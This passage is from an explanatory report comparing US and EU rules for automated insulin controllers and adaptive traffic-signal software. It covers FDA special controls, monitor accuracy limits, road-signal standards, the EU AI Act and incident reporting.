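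Automatic logs are better than complaints for comparing versions because they record hours of use and faults that nobody reports. A pump maker could compare the time users spend with glucose below 54 mg/dL per 1,000 hours of automation on the old and new versions. This comparison would still leave out people who don't upload their data and harms that the sensor doesn't measure, such as ketoacidosis.

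### Less testing in return for more monitoring

In its discussion paper, the FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after release. The monitoring could include repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, and checking for gradual changes in performance. The question covers today's insulin controllers only if they use generative AI, but the same trade-off applies to the others.

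Innolitics strongly favors the trade. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of people, while monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Studies also cost money before a company has any sales. Innolitics sells engineering and regulatory services to companies that make such devices, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that trials are too small to detect rare harms.

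The main argument against the trade is that monitoring often finds a fault only after it has hurt people. Suppose an update causes severe hypoglycemia in 2% of users a year. A year-long trial with 500 people would produce about ten cases. Among 100,000 users, the update would cause about 167 cases in the first month, possibly before anyone had counted them. Independent review of a sample of outputs also works better for advice than for direct control, because the pump has already delivered the insulin by the time a clinician reads the log.

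Monitoring can reasonably replace some testing when a mistake does little harm, can be measured quickly and is easy to reverse. An update that changes only how a signal divides its green time could meet those conditions if the agency also monitors long waits and dangerous queues. A new dosing algorithm doesn't meet them, so insulin software should still go through trials as well as monitoring.

Covington says formal FDA policy could be months or years away. It also notes that the first change control plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them. The FDA could therefore start accepting this trade in individual clearances before it publishes a general rule.

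## What do laws and standards require?

An insulin controller needs the FDA's permission before it can be sold in the US, and its maker must report serious injuries afterwards. Software that times traffic lights needs no comparable permission. Road-signal standards specify the lamps and cabinet in detail but mostly leave green times to the agency that runs the road.

### Three device classes that fit together

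US law automatically puts a new type of medical device in Class III, the strictest class. A maker can ask the FDA for a lower class through the De Novo process. If the agency agrees, it publishes *special controls*, a list of requirements for that type of device. Makers of similar devices can then use a quicker route, the 510(k), by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

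FDA classified the three parts of an automated insulin system separately through its De Novo process, and all are now in Class II. It classified the glucose monitor in March 2018 at Dexcom's request, then the pump in February 2019 and the controller in December 2019, both at Tandem's request. Under the controller's rule, the software may take readings only from a monitor cleared in the monitor class and command only a pump cleared in the pump class, unless FDA accepts another type of device.

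This arrangement lets a company improve one part without redesigning the other two, and lets wearers combine parts from different makers. But parts that each meet their own rule can still fail in combination. Tandem's August 2025 recall, for example, concerned unwanted doses when its software was used with a particular Dexcom sensor.

### How wrong a glucose monitor may be

The monitor's rule is the only one of the three with numerical limits on performance. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires a clinical study that compares the monitor with a laboratory blood test. In adults, the results have to meet these limits:

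| Monitor's reading | Share that must be close | Share that must be roughly right |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |

Across the whole range, more than 87% of readings must be within 20% of the blood test result. The study has to show each percentage with 95% confidence, so the measured percentages must be somewhat higher than the required minimums.

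A monitor can meet the rule and still make errors as large as the 27% in the earlier example, where the sensor read 190 when true glucose was 150. If just under 13% of its 288 daily readings were more than 20% off, that would be about 37 readings a day. Errors above 40% are much rarer, but 1% of a ten-day wear is still 2.4 hours, and the rule's percentages don't prevent those readings from coming one after another. The percentages also pool all the sensors in the study, so if one sensor out of 200 were badly wrong throughout, it would add only about 0.5 percentage points to the share of bad readings.

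Other limits are stricter because they target the most dangerous mistakes. In the study, no reading may be above 180 mg/dL when true glucose is below 70, or below 70 when true glucose is above 180. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is actually falling by more than 2. A controller that predicts glucose relies heavily on the trend, so getting the trend's direction wrong could do more harm than a reading that is off by a few points.

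The rule also requires controls during manufacturing and at release, so that the sensors people buy perform like those in the study, although Abbott's faulty Libre 3 sensors still reached customers.

### What the pump has to do

FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) covers pumps that accept commands from outside software. The maker must test delivery accuracy across the pump's range of rates and volumes, under foreseeable changes in temperature and pressure. The pump must also keep therapy safe when it loses contact with the controller. FDA's example is returning to a safe, preprogrammed rate.

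A pump that accepts commands from two sources can receive conflicting ones. For example, a wearer might manually enter a dose of 3 units just as the controller signals for 0.48. The FDA lists this as a risk and requires tested safeguards against it.

The pump's label must disclose more than the controller's public summary does. It must give the smallest and largest doses and show how many test doses fell into each band of accuracy, from less than 25% of the commanded amount to more than 250%. It must also state the longest time that can pass before a blockage alarm at different delivery rates. That time can be long when delivery is slow. If a pump raised the alarm only after 2 units failed to get through, a person on 0.8 units an hour would wait two and a half hours for it.

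The FDA's list of risks for these pumps includes blockages that the pump fails to detect, but not false detections, which caused the 1,248 serious injuries that Tandem reported for the Mobi. The pump's label doesn't have to give a false-alarm rate for blockages, although a glucose monitor's label must report both false and missed alerts. The general requirement for appropriate hazard detection may cover false alarms, but makers have less reason to measure them when the rule names only missed blockages.

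### The controller's special controls

The rule for the controller, 21 CFR 862.1356, has eight special controls:

| Subject | What the maker must provide |
|---|---|
| 1. Evidence and design | Clinical data from the intended users, a study of whether they can use the device safely, minimum specifications for connected devices, and safe behavior when a connection fails |
| 2. Risk control | A record tracing every hazard to a safeguard tested in the final design |
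| 3. Connections | Secure pairing and data transfer, shared status information such as battery level, and a safe way to update the software |
| 4. Records | A stored log of commands, faults, alarms and lost connections |
| 5. Glucose input | Readings from a cleared integrated monitor |
| 6. Drug delivery | Commands only to a cleared pump of the matching type |
| 7. Training | A plan for both users and health care providers |
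| 8. Labeling | Compatible drugs and devices, clinical results, safety results and warnings |

Some of the requirements address failures that would not show up in an average glucose figure. A maker that wants its controller to work with several insulins needs data for each, or a clinical reason why the data is unnecessary. A controller tuned to one insulin could give too much of another that takes longer to act. The label must rule out use in children except where data or other information shows that the controller is safe for them. It must also report how often severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis occurred in the clinical study.

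If the controller runs on a phone, the maker must specify which phones are good enough and make sure users' phones meet the specification. The controller must also keep operating safely when it receives data outside the expected bounds. That requirement might not have caught Tandem's first Control-IQ+ fault, because a reading of 260 mg/dL is well within a monitor's normal range. Finding the fault would have required testing the software itself.

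The rule for the controller sets no minimum time in range and no maximum rate of severe hypoglycemia. Instead, it repeatedly requires evidence that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA". This is probably unavoidable to some extent. A laboratory test can show whether a glucose reading is correct, but no test can establish the one correct dose, because that depends on what the person eats and does next. As a result, outsiders can't tell from the rule how much evidence was enough for a particular product.

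The rule doesn't mention machine learning, so a neural network that commands a pump has to meet the same eight controls as a controller that uses a set of equations. FDA can ask harder questions about the network, but the rule doesn't list any.

### Guidance and security duties

FDA also published guidance in 2023 on *physiologic closed-loop control* devices, which measure something in the body and automatically adjust treatment in response. It covers medical devices generally and advises on sensor problems, differences between patients, and fallback modes. It also asks makers to consider whether users will trust the automation too much or lose the skills to take over. Guidance isn't binding, so a maker can use another method if it satisfies the law.

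Makers of some medical devices have binding cybersecurity duties under section 524B, which Congress added to the main US law on medical devices. The section has applied to new submissions since March 2023. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must give FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release. It must also provide regular security updates, and urgent ones when a critical weakness could cause uncontrolled risks.

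The list of components matters because a pump's app may contain code from dozens of suppliers. If one of them announces a flaw in its Bluetooth software, the pump maker can check the list in minutes instead of searching every product. The older Medtronic pumps, which the company couldn't adequately fix with an update, would have much more trouble meeting today's requirements.

Makers also have to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 calendar days of learning about them. The limit is five working days if preventing serious harm to the public requires urgent action. Makers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Patients have no duty to report, which is one reason the counts of these events are incomplete.

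### Autonomous devices without a rule of their own

FDA has no equally detailed rule for most other medical devices that act by themselves. In September 2026, it released a 50-page draft guidance on surgical robots, which covers delays, control of the instruments, cybersecurity and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The draft applies to robots under a qualified practitioner's direct control or supervision. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) explains that the draft excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from another room, though FDA says some of its advice may be relevant to them.

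FDA scheduled a public workshop on the excluded robots for December 2 and 3, 2026. FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) describes the aim as understanding users' experience and discussing benefits and risks. The workshop's topics include terminology, which suggests that binding requirements will not come soon.

FDA is considering an approach to generative AI modeled on how doctors qualify, because nobody can test every sentence a user might type. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. A device would first be tested broadly on clinical knowledge, safety and communication, and its maker would then confirm its performance under real or realistic clinical conditions. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* argues that the ideas for review before release fit within existing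 processes, but that some ideas for control after release may need new legal powers.

If a language model controlled a pump, such an exam would be a poor substitute for the insulin rule, because a model could explain ketoacidosis perfectly and still repeat a dose when confirmation of the first was lost. The FDA could reasonably require both the exam and the existing controls on communication, logging and fallback.

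### US road-signal standards

The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD), which the Federal Highway Administration publishes, is the national standard for signs, markings and signals on public roads. Its eleventh edition took effect in January 2024. The manual distinguishes mandatory "standards" from "guidance", which engineers should normally follow but may depart from with good reason.

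Some mandatory provisions do restrict timing software. The length of the yellow light can't vary from one cycle to the next within the same timing plan, so an optimizer may not shorten it when traffic is heavy. Software also may not shorten the all-red interval from cycle to cycle, but it may extend it when a detector predicts that a driver will run the red light. After the pedestrian countdown or flashing hand ends, at least three seconds must pass before conflicting traffic gets a green light.

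Other provisions are only guidance, including a yellow light of about 3 to 6 seconds and a crossing time based on a walking speed of 3.5 feet per second. A city can depart from the usual crossing time if its engineers can justify it. The manual has no formula for the length of a green light and sets no general maximum wait. It recommends that engineers review timing regularly. Conventional adaptive software arguably does this all day, but without an engineer's judgment.

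A lesser-known federal rule, 23 CFR Part 940, applies more directly to the optimizer. When an agency uses federal highway money for intelligent transport technology, it must carry out a *systems engineering analysis* scaled to the project's size. The analysis has to cover the system's requirements, how the agency will test it, and who will operate and maintain it. An agency could use the analysis to require a maximum wait for cyclists and a test for queues near a railway. But the rule doesn't set a performance standard that the system must meet, and it doesn't apply to a city that buys the software with its own money.

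NEMA's TS 2 standard covers the equipment in a traffic signal cabinet, including electrical connections, tolerance of heat and cold, the functions of the controller unit, and the monitor that detects conflicting greens. NEMA is a manufacturers' association, so the standard becomes binding mainly when an agency writes it into a purchase contract. The standard limits an outside optimizer only indirectly, because the optimizer's requests have to pass through the controller unit. Its electrical requirements don't rule out a request that would leave a side street waiting for five minutes.

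### The European standard

EN 12675 sets functional safety requirements for traffic-signal controllers in Europe. It covers faults such as conflicting greens, a missing red light and intervals that are too short, and how the controller must respond to them. The standard has different performance classes, and the road authority or national rules determine which ones a controller must meet. Like TS 2, it isn't law by itself.

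The table shows how far each document reaches.

| Document | Lamps and cabinet | Timing optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| MUTCD | What drivers and pedestrians may see, and when | Limits on yellow, all-red and crossing intervals, but no test of the optimizer |
| 23 CFR Part 940 | Equipment in federally funded projects | Written requirements and testing, with no pass mark |
| NEMA TS 2 | Electrical, environmental and functional requirements | Only the limits that the controller unit enforces |
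| EN 12675 | Detection of dangerous faults and the response to them | Only the limits that the controller enforces |

The boundary in the last two rows applies only while the optimizer runs separately from the safety functions. Keeping them separate also makes compliance much cheaper, because a supplier can change the optimizer without repeating every safety test.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for *high-risk* AI systems, including requirements for risk management, data quality, logging, accuracy and human oversight. The Act applies to insulin controllers and traffic signals in different ways.

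Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device. Insulin controllers need that assessment. EU device rules are stricter here than American ones, because they name closed-loop systems as an example of a therapeutic device in the highest class, Class III. The Act also lists as high-risk AI systems that are "safety components in the management and operation of" critical infrastructure, including road traffic.

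A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for traffic to December 2, 2027, and those for medical devices to August 2, 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different list in the Act. If lawmakers adopt that change, most of the high-risk duties will not apply directly to these devices, and any AI requirements will come mainly through medical-device law.

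The EU AI Act may not cover a controller whose rules were written by hand. It defines AI partly by a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs, and excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Act would therefore probably cover a neural network trained to imitate max-pressure control but not max-pressure control itself, although the two might choose the same green lights.

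### Is a timing optimizer a safety component?

The Act defines a safety component as one that either performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. A traffic-signal optimizer that only reduces delay doesn't perform a safety function, but its failure could endanger people, for example by letting a queue of cars reach a railway crossing.

The Act's introductory text suggests a narrower reading for critical infrastructure. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect people or infrastructure but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms. Under that reading, software that sets how long traffic lights stay green is part of ordinary operation and would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

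Whether a traffic signal optimizer counts as a safety component should depend on what it can change. If it only divides green time between phases, and separate equipment enforces the yellow, all-red and pedestrian crossing times, it probably isn't a safety component. Camera software that extends the crossing time for a slow walker probably is, because its purpose is to protect people. An optimizer that decides whether left-turning drivers get their own phase falls between these cases, because that choice affects the risk of collisions.

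A supplier has a financial reason to describe its product as a tool for reducing delay. A city would be wise to ask which commands the software can send, because those commands affect what happens at the junction however the product is described.

If an optimizer counts as high-risk, its supplier can assess its compliance without an outside body. Systems already in use before the deadline are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. However, under the original Act, suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, and public authorities run most signals.

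Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight, in proportion to their risk and autonomy. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice problems, avoid relying on it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every command.

A safe stop is harder to define for a pump than for a signal, because both of the pump's fallbacks can be dangerous. The Act also requires organizations that use high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it. A hospital would have that duty, but someone wearing a pump at home wouldn't, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use. Oversight at home therefore depends almost entirely on what the maker built into the device and its training.

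### Three documents on AI in infrastructure

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, governs US federal agencies' own use of AI. It defines *high-impact* AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including safety-critical traffic control and the medical functions of devices. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide human oversight. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system or get a waiver from its chief AI officer.

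The memorandum would cover AI-controlled traffic signals that the National Park Service operated, but not a city's signals or a pump that a patient buys. A search for "Artificial Intelligence" may miss later versions of such policies, because an executive order now has federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead, as FDA notes on its website.

Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) mostly protects people's freedom to own and use computing resources. It also requires anyone who deploys an AI system that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure in the state to have a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The law doesn't require a license or independent testing. It was written with facilities such as power plants and refineries in mind, so it is doubtful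 whether an ordinary junction counts as critical infrastructure.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in several countries published guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. It advises operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, test it, keep people accountable and plan for failure. It particularly cautions against letting language models make safety decisions. The guidance is not legally binding, though a city could write it into a contract, and a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

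None of these documents gives a driver in an ordinary American city the right to know that an independent party has tested the software that controls the traffic signals.

### Do the hazards justify the difference?

The table compares the main duties in the US.

| | Insulin controller | Adaptive signal software |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | FDA clearance before sale | No national product approval; the road agency decides |
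| Testing | Clinical data, user studies and tests of every safeguard | Depends on the contract, plus a systems engineering analysis for federally funded projects |
| Oversight | Training for users and clinicians, with alarms and logs | Engineering judgment and the agency's own staffing |
| Incident reporting | Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | No national duty to report harm linked to timing software |
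| Responsibility | Mainly the maker, with a plan for sharing duties between connected companies | Mainly the road agency, with the supplier's share set by contract |

The last row of the table simplifies liability. An injured pump user can sue the maker, though federal law may block some claims. Someone injured at a junction usually has to sue a public body, which state law often protects from claims about planning decisions. Failure to follow the MUTCD can strengthen the claim. Negligence would be much harder to prove if the green light was too short but legal.

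It makes sense to approve insulin controllers more strictly than traffic signal controllers. Separate hardware can block conflicting green lights, but no simple interlock can recognize an insulin dose based on a false reading. Requiring every city to run a clinical-style trial before changing its green times would be very expensive and would delay improvements that probably prevent some crashes, judging by the Virginia and Pennsylvania studies.

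That argument is weaker when the optimizer can affect collisions while staying within the legal limits. In simulation, the controllers that Li, Liu and colleagues trained only to cut delay caused more collisions than fixed timing did, and a conflict monitor would have allowed their green signals. The effect on real streets could be much smaller, but suppliers should have to test for it before their software controls traffic signals. Current US rules don't clearly require such a test.

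The number of people exposed is also a reason for more scrutiny. Suppose a supplier's update raises crashes by 5% at 500 junctions that each have five a year. That would be 125 extra crashes a year, but only one every four years at any given junction, too few for a local engineer to notice. To detect the increase, someone would have to combine records from many cities and know which version was running at each junction.

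The difference in incident reporting between insulin pumps and traffic signals is therefore the hardest to justify. Reporting duties already exist in road transport, where US regulators require makers of automated driving systems to report certain crashes. Signal suppliers and agencies could report confirmed software faults, unplanned flashing and crashes in which a timing error may have played a part. Many cases would go unreported, as they do for insulin pumps, and reporting would take some staff time at agencies. But pump recall notices exist largely because the law makes companies collect and report such information, and a city choosing signal software has no comparable record to consult.
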